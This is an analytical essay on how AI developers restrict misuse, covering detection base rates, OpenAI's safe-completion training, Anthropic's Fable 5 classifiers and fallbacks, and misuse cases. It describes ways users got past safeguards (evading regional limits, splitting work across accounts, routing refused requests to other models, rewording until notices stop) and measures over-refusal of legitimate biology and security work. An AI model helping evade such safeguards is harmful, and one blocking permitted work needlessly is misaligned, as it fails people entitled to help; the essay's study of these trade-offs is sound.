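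That is an impressive number for about a month's work, but it is the number of flaws found, not fixed. The hospital in the earlier example needed 187 days to fix a device. If someone found the flaw on the first day of a six-and-a-half-month head start, the hospital would finish just before attackers could find it too. If the head start were only three months, attackers would have about three months to exploit the flaw before the hospital fixed it. Technology companies can patch their own servers much faster, so Glasswing's first partners may have gained more from the delay than the organisations that use their products.

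The counterfactual test applies to defenders too, since the participants could probably have found some of the 10,000 flaws with other models instead of Mythos. Stamos's open letter goes further and argues that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", but Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model. If the letter is right, the export controls and Anthropic's own decision to keep Mythos for selected partners both achieved very little. If Anthropic is right, early access was valuable to defenders, and the government had better grounds to worry about a bypass that might expose the whole model.

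### Have blocked users actually moved?

All of this concerns what people could do with other systems. To show that a restriction actually displaced someone, an investigator would have to link a refusal or ban to the same person's later use of another tool. This is difficult because each provider can see only its own users. Running an open-weight model at home leaves no logs with any provider, so people who have switched entirely to such models are the hardest to detect.

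The evidence is best for sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which people used open-weight models to make them. They also cite a Telegram bot that people had used to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020, before today's image generators existed. Many abusers have therefore used tools that the main AI companies don't control, but these cases don't show how many of them first tried a commercial generator and switched when it refused.

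The evidence on hacking is more ambiguous. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that sellers on the dark web were advertising tools to find software flaws automatically, but it was unclear whether these tools used open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues mention several "uncensored" versions of open-weight models that people have published online. Some people evidently want models that do not refuse, but they include novelists and security researchers as well as criminals.

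Some blocked users stay with the model that blocked them and try to get back in. Bettelheim and Owens reported that people doing research linked to hostile states were routinely getting round Anthropic's access controls. They would have had less reason to do this if they could download an equally good model, so this is modest evidence that the restriction withheld something they valued. It is also evidence that the restriction did not always work. Users who went elsewhere would not appear in Anthropic's records.

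The June suspension could provide a better test. Everyone lost Fable 5 on the same evening and later regained it on the same day, for reasons unrelated to any particular user's behavior. Rival providers could check whether suspicious requests about hacking rose on June 13 and fell in July. A rise would suggest that people had switched systems, although many of them would be defenders who needed to finish their work.

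Bans on "nudification" apps such as DeepNude may also produce useful evidence. The European Union's ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission, so it is much too early to see its effects. A ban can make it harder for a company to run such a service openly, but it cannot remove the models from people's laptops. Kapoor and colleagues thought that stopping the spread of general image models was no longer feasible, though governments and websites could crack down on models tailored to make sexual images and on the distribution of the images themselves.

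Visits to the banned services will be a poor measure of whether the ban works, since they would fall even if every user moved to another tool. The number of victims who report new images would be more informative, though publicity about the ban may increase reports by encouraging more victims to come forward.

### The people who give up

Supporters of restriction, including Anderljung and Hazell, reply that not everyone will bother to switch.

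The history of fake sexual images suggests that convenience matters a great deal to misusers. People could make such images with Photoshop long before AI, but it took some skill. Kapoor and colleagues report that a model tailored to the task, once published, is much easier for non-experts to use, and that people had made vast amounts of this material with open-weight models in the previous two years. This growth suggests that the skill required had deterred some people. We cannot tell how many, because some of the growth may come from the same people making more images.

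The effort of using a weaker substitute also deters some hackers more than others. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their altered gpt-oss model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They thought a well-funded group could make that many attempts in private, for example while searching publicly available code for flaws. Someone trying to break into a live network unnoticed would probably find that many attempts too risky.

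A restriction that deters most people may still leave most of the harm in place. Suppose that 90 casual misusers would each do one unit of harm and ten professionals would each do 50, for a total of 590. If all the casual misusers give up and all the professionals switch to an equally good tool, the restriction stops 90% of the misusers but only about 15% of the harm. This worry is reasonable for cyberattacks on infrastructure, and more so for state weapons programmes, which can afford to build their own tools. It is much weaker for fake nudes, because a teenager with an easy app can badly hurt a classmate. A nudification ban could therefore prevent a lot of harm even if a patient person with a laptop can get round it.

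## Can a developer tell harmful purposes from harmless ones?

Purpose-based control works only if the developer can recognise a harmful purpose. Apart from an identity check, the developer's evidence is mostly the request and the account's other activity.

### One harmful request in 100,000

Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, 100 of them from people who intend harm. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

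| | Received | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |
| All requests | 10,000,000 | about 10,100 |

The detector is very accurate, but only about 1% of the requests it flags are harmful, because there are so many harmless requests that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms.

Still, a flag raises the chance that a request is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. How the developer can reasonably respond depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It might send every flagged request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does. Banning every flagged account would punish roughly 100 innocent people for each misuser. Having an employee spend ten minutes reading each flagged request would take about 1,700 hours.

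Half of the flags would be right if the detector wrongly flagged only one harmless request in 100,000, a hundred times fewer than in the example. Adding a second check is more realistic. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 98 harmful requests and only ten harmless ones would remain flagged. But a second detector that reads the same words will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check needs to use different evidence, such as the account's history.

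### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI used to train its models to either answer fully or refuse, depending on the intent a prompt seemed to express. This worked well for openly malicious prompts but was "brittle" for others, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which describes how OpenAI changed its method for GPT-5.

The main example in OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* is a question about the current and wiring needed to set off a small firework charge from a distance. The paper explains that the person asking could be planning a July 4th display, doing a school project or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3 model gave full specifications when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused when it began with "Tell me how to light", although both versions asked for the same information and neither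 mentioned hurting anyone. A bomber could therefore have got the answer by writing like an engineer, and a hobbyist who wrote casually could have been refused.

For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model by grading its answers instead. Automated graders gave each answer a safety score *s*, from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance, and a helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1. The model's reward was the product:

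**r = h × s**

An answer could count as helpful for doing what the user asked or for offering a good alternative. The table uses invented scores to show the effect.

| Answer to the firework question | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safety standards and a circuit model without numbers | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

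GPT-5's actual answer resembled the last row. It withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and gave a generic circuit model for the user to fill in.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing, but now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may now describe car thieves' methods in broad terms. But if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should withhold even general information that it would give someone else.

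OpenAI replaced a purpose-based control with something much closer to a capability restriction, and now considers purpose only when people state their intent. A licensed firework technician and a bomber now get the same limited answer. This avoids having to guess who is who, but it gives the technician less help than o3 did.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In one experiment, they compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model with the new training was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on openly malicious ones, though slightly less safe when malicious prompts asked for help with crimes. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of only refusing.

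They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The models differ in many other ways, and the controlled experiment found no such gain on malicious prompts, so much of the 10-point gain may not have come from the new method.

OpenAI graded its own models against its own policy, but it also hired people who had not seen the policy to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, these raters judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

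The new method also seems to make mistakes less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. This is an advantage over guessing intent, because a refusal-trained model that wrongly trusts a user answers in full, whereas a model trained to limit its answers may still leave out the most dangerous details.

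### The same task in different words

OpenAI's method makes the wording of a request matter less, but a later test suggests that wording still matters a lot. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks. Each task had a harmless, an ambiguous and an openly malicious version, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous one. In an invented example, a homeowner asks why her burglar alarm might fail, someone else asks the same question without giving a reason, and a third person asks it after saying they want to rob the house.

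On average, the models answered all five wordings of the ambiguous request safely in 53% of the sets, all five unsafely in 21%, and some safely and others unsafely in 25%. Someone who tried all five wordings would therefore have got at least one unsafe answer in nearly half of the sets.

Those figures probably overstate the effect of wording. Uppaal and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models they were testing, to grade the answers. If it graded 5% of safe answers as unsafe, about 23% of sets of five safe answers would appear mixed. They checked the grader against human annotators and found that, on ambiguous prompts, its harm scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while a typical annotator differed from the others by 0.56. Most of the models also ran with some randomness, so the same wording might have produced a different answer the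 second time. An attacker can exploit that randomness as easily as a change of wording, but can't exploit a grading mistake.

A second finding is awkward for OpenAI's approach, which encourages general answers to risky questions. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to ambiguous prompts by type:

| Type of answer | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General information on the topic requested | 58% |
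| A direct answer to the request | 52% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 19% |

General information can be enough for someone with practical skills. A skilled burglar who learns which part of an alarm is weak may not need instructions for defeating it. The comparison does not prove that general answers are as dangerous as direct ones, because models may have given general answers mostly to the riskiest questions. The low figure for safer tasks is unsurprising, since that group included only answers that made the task safer.

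Models with similar average safety scores can respond differently to a change of intent. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 more often gave safe responses to all three versions of the same task. GPT-5.4 also did best on a combined measure of safety and helpfulness, but it scored only 0.56 out of 1. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, because a model can rarely give much safe help with a malicious request.

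To find out why models gave unsafe answers, Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the prompt again, without its earlier answer, and asked what kind of response was appropriate. Some models often recommended an unrestricted answer, so they had not detected the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often recommended limits that their own answers had broken. Understanding the user's purpose better would not fix this second kind of failure, but a separate classifier might, because it only has to judge the request, not write a careful answer as well.

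The test used single, artificial prompts and did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Real users can ask follow-up questions, which gives an attacker more chances to extract details and the developer more evidence about what the attacker wants.

### Sorting cyber requests by activity

Anthropic uses separate classifiers. After restoring Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it published the four categories that the classifiers are meant to sort cybersecurity requests into.

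| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, breaking out of a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
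| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

These categories describe activities, and Anthropic ranks them mainly by how much more they help attackers than defenders. Purpose matters less than the names suggest. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, for example to check whether an attacker could get past their antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks these techniques because the possible harm is so great.

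Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who does the work and "under what authorization". A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot verify either.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so the margin blocks much of the low-risk category and some benign work.

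Suppose the classifier gives each request a risk score and the developer chooses the score at which to block. In the earlier example, a more lenient threshold might have caught 90 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2,000 harmless ones. The stricter threshold catches nine more harmful requests but flags about 8,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 900 for each additional harmful request caught. This could be well worth it if one of the nine would have led to an attack on a power grid. It is not worth it if all nine users can get the same help from another model, especially since the extra false flags fall on legitimate users.

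The safety margin lets a developer act without knowing the user's purpose. Widening it catches more misusers, but it does not help the classifier distinguish them from other users.

### Scientists whose aims are unclear

Sometimes even a full investigation does not reveal a user's purpose. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes the five biology cases mentioned earlier. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

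| Research | Possible benefit | Reasons for concern | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Vaccines and treatments | The work was planned for a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Early warning of a pandemic | The researcher hid their identity and probably had access to the virus | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
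| Studying how pox viruses disable immunity | Weakened viruses | A state-associated laboratory used covertly resold access | Allowed the work |
| Designing molecules based on venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | The same methods could produce paralysing agents | Allowed nearly all of it |
| Redesigning toxins | New medicines | The researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of them vague | Allowed nearly all of it |

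The classifiers did fairly well at what Anthropic built them to do. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, but only with old or small Claude models, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. In the pox case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, which proposed deleting a gene to weaken the virus. The classifiers allowed this, though knowing which gene makes a virus dangerous could also help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that effect.

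Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate and shut it down anyway. News headlines made the cases sound more like foiled plots. In the two toxin and venom cases, Anthropic said it banned the users because they had evaded its regional limits. A developer can establish that someone is using its model from a country it does not serve, even when it cannot establish what they are using it for.

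Evading the limits is weak evidence of a harmful purpose, because a scientist in the same country with a harmless purpose would have to evade them too. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. The figure is not a count of weapons projects or an estimate of how many there might be among all users.

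The scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they would have passed a perfect lie detector test. To find the harmful purpose, a developer would have had to learn about the institution and the people directing it.

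Developers also cannot reliably identify the most dangerous users by looking for openly stated intent to cause harm. Anthropic thinks people who state such intent are often unsophisticated, because competent attackers hide their aims. OpenAI's rule of refusing people who announce an attack is sensible, but it mainly stops careless attackers.

Anthropic concludes that classifiers cannot allow beneficial biology while blocking harmful biology, and that only trusted access can safely provide the most advanced biological capabilities. The five cases support the claim about classifiers better than the claim about trusted access. Several of these researchers apparently worked at real institutions, so an identity check might have confirmed what they said about themselves. Trusted access would exclude them only if it also considered their employer or country.

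Somebody has to decide which institutions deserve suspicion. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun objects to companies having to make such value judgements without democratic oversight. A government agency might have better intelligence about foreign laboratories, but it would be just as uncertain about what the individual scientists wanted.

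### When a pattern reveals the purpose

Anthropic's report also describes a company in China that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the company used more than 4,700 of these profiles to talk to at least 25,000 users. It had told these users that the service was entirely human. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic could see the fraud only when it looked at the whole operation.

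In another case, a user in Russia asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic describes each of these requests as mundane, but the same user also had Claude help write briefings for a director on how to get around European trade controls. Halfway through building software to simulate attacks on air defences, a third user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

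OpenAI relied on similar evidence in October 2026, when it banned the accounts behind two influence campaigns. Antoniuk (2026) describes both in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Russian operators controlled a supposed research centre on relations between India and Latin America. They hired local researchers, who apparently did not know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets.

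An honest journalist might ask ChatGPT to improve an article about the conflict between the United States and Iran. It is much harder to think of an honest reason for one group to write under seven invented names, prepare pitches to editors under those names and generate batches of social media comments. Some operators also described their activities in their requests. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian accounts appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors.

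OpenAI could be more confident about these users than Anthropic could about the biologists because the deception was itself the misuse. Once it had established that the journalists did not exist, OpenAI did not need to know what the operators thought they were achieving. But an honest biologist may have a good reason to study how a virus becomes more dangerous. OpenAI could also compare what users wrote in ChatGPT with what later appeared online, while an experiment in a foreign laboratory usually produces no public result to compare with.

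Patterns take time to emerge, however. OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on October 8, 2026, but the earliest article it traced to the fake journalists dates from July 2025. By then, some of the Russian campaign's false claims had spread widely enough to prompt official denials. Late detection may be tolerable for propaganda, most of which has little effect, but it would be a serious failure if the user had been designing a pathogen.

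It is also uncertain which patterns indicate danger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) questions the traditional assumption that a hacker's technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk they pose. One reason is that AI can now supply the sophistication. Anthropic's September report describes individuals attacking several victims in campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier.

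### How much a longer record adds

Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning harm, and monitoring looks for warning signs that are each three times as common among misusers as among other users. A single sign is weak evidence, but if the signs are independent, each one found triples the odds that the user has a harmful purpose.

| Signs found in one user's record | Chance that the user is planning harm |
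|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 33,000 |
| 2 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 5 | about 1 in 410 |
| 10 | about 37% |

Ten weak signs together are far more useful than a flag from the very accurate detector in the first example. A 37% chance may still be too low for a ban, but it would easily justify having a person read the record.

The signs are rarely independent, though. A vaccine researcher who asks about a dangerous virus once will probably ask again, so the tenth question provides hardly any new evidence about their purpose. A longer record helps most when it contains different kinds of evidence. In the toxin case, the request to keep the descriptions vague was more informative than another question about toxins would have been, though it could also have been meant to protect a commercial secret.

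Longer observation also helps much less if the provider cannot link a user's requests across accounts. If the user with ten warning signs divides the work among five accounts, with two signs in each, a provider judging each account separately would estimate only about a 1 in 11,000 chance that it belongs to a misuser.

In Anthropic's report, people developing guided rockets in Yemen spread the work over many sessions so that none would show the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, and its investigators eventually connected the rest. By then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that it could use without Claude. In a Russian project to develop a swarm of attack drones, eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the group contained only ordinary freelance work, so someone who saw only those eight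 would have had no reason to worry.

The opposite problem occurs when many people share an account. The pox virus application came from an account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In such an account, warning signs from two harmless customers would look like a pattern, and one dangerous customer could go unnoticed among the others. Stolen accounts also mix different people's activity. In another case, criminals spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a key stolen from a legitimate customer, so the record began with that company's honest work.

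Bans do not always end the activity either. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform that served the chikungunya researchers, but the operator returned within days under new identities. Stronger identity checks would make this harder. They might not have helped with the researchers, because some of them continued to reach Claude through partner companies with zero data retention, which left no logs.

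Misuse spread across several providers is harder to counter, because each provider sees only part of the work. The chikungunya platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so the most revealing ones might never have appeared in Anthropic's logs. The dating company used Claude for its invented people and other companies' models to make images and give its human workers suggested replies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other video models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warned that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform.

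Providers can piece together some of what a user does across different services by sharing what they find. Anthropic passed on information to other AI companies in both the chikungunya and the dating cases. But one company first has to notice something suspicious, and sharing beyond suspicious cases would give competitors information about customers who are nearly all innocent. Sharing also wouldn't cover models that people run themselves. The user who chose the targets in Taiwan, for example, had connected the same software to a model on an internal network.

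## What restrictions cost legitimate users

A developer that cannot recognise a user's purpose often blocks a whole subject, even for people with honest reasons to work on it. Claude Fable 5 is a good example to examine because Anthropic has described the model's biology safeguards at each stage and published some figures on their effects.

### Biology from June to November

Anthropic calls a switch from Fable 5 to a weaker model a "fallback". After the launch on June 9, 2026, fallbacks affected scientists as well as people asking about their symptoms or homework.

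Some scientists complained immediately. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, who imagined Fable telling someone working on AI for cancer, "Sorry, I can't help you." He was mainly mocking separate limits on AI development, so his remark is weaker evidence about biology than Anthropic's own admission in August that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

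Anthropic made that admission after rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should catch, asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now answer many more everyday health questions and give doctors more help with clinical tasks.

Biologists may have regained less than 85% of what they had lost. If 90 of every 100 fallbacks came from patients and students and ten came from researchers, Anthropic could eliminate 85 of the 90 and report an 85% improvement without helping a single researcher. In September, Anthropic described the result more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on benign requests about "elementary biology and medical questions".

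| 2026 | Treatment of biology requests from the general public |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 sends nearly all of them to Opus 4.8 |
| August 7 | Fable 5 answers most everyday questions but sends virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5 |
| September | Fable 5.1 still sends life-science research and development to Opus models |
| November | Anthropic offers its most advanced biology capabilities through Mythos 5.2, for vetted users only |

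The restriction now also applies to another class of model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 is so much better at biology than Opus 5 that it needs classifiers similar to Fable's. Opus 5.5 sends dual-use requests to Opus 5, which has only the narrower safeguards of older models. A virologist without special access therefore can't use Opus 5.5 for this work either.

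Anthropic now says that its false positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and frontier AI development. The biology rate doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks virologists, and it could be zero even if the classifier blocked all of them. Anthropic wants the classifier to catch dual-use research, so a vaccine researcher's blocked question about a virus doesn't count as a false positive.

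Restrictions can also add to legitimate users' bills. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before the model responds, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A biologist with a legitimate request may therefore pay for the refusal as well as for the weaker model's answer.

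### A small share of all use

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Fable's safeguards trigger in under 5% of *sessions*, but pharmaphorum turned this into a claim about 95% of "cases". A session of 20 requests counts even if only one triggers a fallback, so the share of requests affected was probably well below 5%.

But in Anthropic's apps, one flagged request keeps the rest of the conversation on the weaker model unless the user switches back, and switching back may trigger the same safeguard because the flagged request is still there. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger a fallback with something they didn't write.

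An average over all sessions also hides who is affected. In this invented example, the safeguards affect fewer than one session in 20, but nine out of ten sessions of professional biology:

| | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional biology | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Everything else | 9,700 | 194 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 464 | 4.6% |

The average can improve because the people affected give up. If all the biologists in the example stopped using Fable, the overall share would fall to 2%, although the safeguards would be no more precise.

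Independent tests found a similar pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, first letting Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable refused, then counting those refusals as failures. Fable's overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th.

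These results also suggest that a fallback can be harmless. About 40% of the correct answers on GPQA must have come from Opus 4.8, and someone who only wanted the right answer lost nothing on those questions. Biologists lose most on work that Opus cannot do, such as a long research project, and a test made of separate questions largely doesn't measure that loss.

### What independent evaluators could not measure

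Evaluators had trouble telling which model they were testing. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded fallbacks to another model in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs. Most evaluators used the API, where Fable refused unless they had set up a fallback.

Fable refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, sometimes switching to Opus halfway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed by itself and 17.6% on tasks Opus took over. The safeguards may have lowered the pass rate, but the tasks that triggered them may also have been harder.

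When testing Fable, Artificial Analysis let Opus answer about 8% of the tasks in its index. Fable still came first, but its score combines the work of two models. The score reflects fairly well what a customer gets, but it is a poor measure of Fable's own abilities. It may also go out of date quickly, since Anthropic can change the classifiers without releasing a new model.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, did not run its verified evaluation. It objected to Anthropic's requirement to keep all requests for 30 days, which would have meant handing over its private test questions. This problem came from monitoring users, and the foundation would have faced it even if Fable had answered every question.

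The Batch concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly. This is true for the outside organisations it describes, but Anthropic invited some external testers, including METR, to evaluate the model before launch. Testing the full model therefore required Anthropic's permission, so an independent scientist who doubts that Mythos is dangerous enough to justify the block cannot easily check.

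### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic told users when a biology or cybersecurity request went to Opus, but it originally planned to hide another restriction. Fable's 319-page system card said the model would give less effective help with frontier AI development, such as designing specialised chips or building systems to train large models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which said that Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic might alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or use a slightly retrained version.

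The episode is useful evidence about what happens when a developer hides a restriction, although building an AI model is not misuse in the sense used here. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up competitors whose models might be equally risky but have weaker safeguards.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected at least 30% of it. If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been at least 3%. Either way, a few AI developers would have received deliberately weaker answers far more often than 0.03% of the time.

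The protest began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect their own position. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. He proposed in Fortune (2026) that the leading company should not use its top model to develop frontier AI, but that everyone else should be able to.

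Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

Anthropic said it used invisible safeguards in Fable 5 because people can probe visible ones, which therefore have to be robust and take longer to develop. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, launch sooner and block very few harmless requests (statement reposted by frb on Hacker News, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*).

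Developers who tell users when a safeguard intervenes may block a wider range of wordings, including some from harmless users, because the notices help attackers find wordings that get through. Suppose one wording in 50 gets past a classifier. If the system announces every intervention, an attacker can write a program that rewords the request until the notice stops appearing. If the system hides its interventions, the attacker has to judge the quality of 50 answers, which takes expertise.

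The best-equipped developers would probably have discovered the secret safeguard before long, since they could have sent the same tasks to Fable and Opus and noticed that Fable was suspiciously bad at some of them. Less careful users might have trusted a weakened answer. Anyone working on AI who got a poor answer could have wondered whether Anthropic had interfered, even if the safeguard never touched their request, so the 0.03% figure understates the harm to legitimate users.

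After the reversal, the spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers. But by September, according to Anthropic, frontier AI development was one of the three categories with the lowest false positive rates. The company gives no figures, but if this is right, the safeguard could be visible without staying imprecise.

### What security defenders lost

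According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers sent most of them to Opus. Defenders without access to Mythos therefore gained almost nothing from Fable 5 on these tasks.

With Fable 5.1 in September, programmers using Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because Fable was allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities. Searching compiled programs for flaws still triggered a fallback, which matters to a hospital that wants to check an old device but cannot get the source code from its manufacturer.

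Models with stricter safeguards can score lower even on general programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they kept Fable from completing about one in 12 of the tasks that Mythos could complete.

The latest results suggest that defenders without special access are still at a disadvantage. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, while Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%. The public version of Opus 5.5 may redirect requests for penetration tests and exploits to Opus 4.8, which is weaker still.

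None of these scores measures how many attacks defenders failed to stop or how many hours they lost. Hugging Face reportedly could not use frontier models while responding to an incident, which is a more concrete harm, but a single case cannot show how often this happens. Verification programmes reduce the burden on defenders who qualify, though a few days' wait for approval is too long for someone already under attack.

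### How much research did the block delay?

Nobody has published a count of the experiments biologists abandoned or postponed because of Fable's safeguards. The best available evidence is a comparison of the model scientists could not use with the one they got instead.

At launch, Anthropic reported that its protein design experts had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. That figure overstates the loss to blocked scientists, because they still had Opus, which could presumably do some of the same work. In a more relevant, blinded comparison, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. This suggests a real loss of quality, but the judgments come from the company's own staff, and a hypothesis that looks better on paper may still fail in the laboratory.

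The restrictions' effect on legitimate users also changed as Anthropic released new models. Terminal-Bench-Science tests whether models can do scientific work on a computer. It covers more than the blocked subjects, and the scores for the Fable models include any tasks that an Opus model took over.

| Model | Score on Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 24.7% |
| Opus 5 | 29.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% |
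| Fable 5.2 | 74.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 75.3% |

In August, a biologist whose requests went to Opus 5 may have lost very little on work of this kind, since Opus 5 did at least as well as Fable 5, with a difference within the margin of error. A month later, Fable 5.1 scored almost twice as high as Opus 5. The same rule then put anyone still limited to Opus 5 at a much greater disadvantage, because scientists in other fields could use the better model.

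Fable 5.2 scored 0.7 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.2, so the safeguards hardly affected the overall score. This is another average over many kinds of work, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards hindered virologists more than astronomers.

On a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards. Scientists would therefore lose little on this task if they could use Opus 5.5 without safeguards. But Opus 5.5 passes molecular design requests to Opus 5, which Anthropic's comparison does not include.

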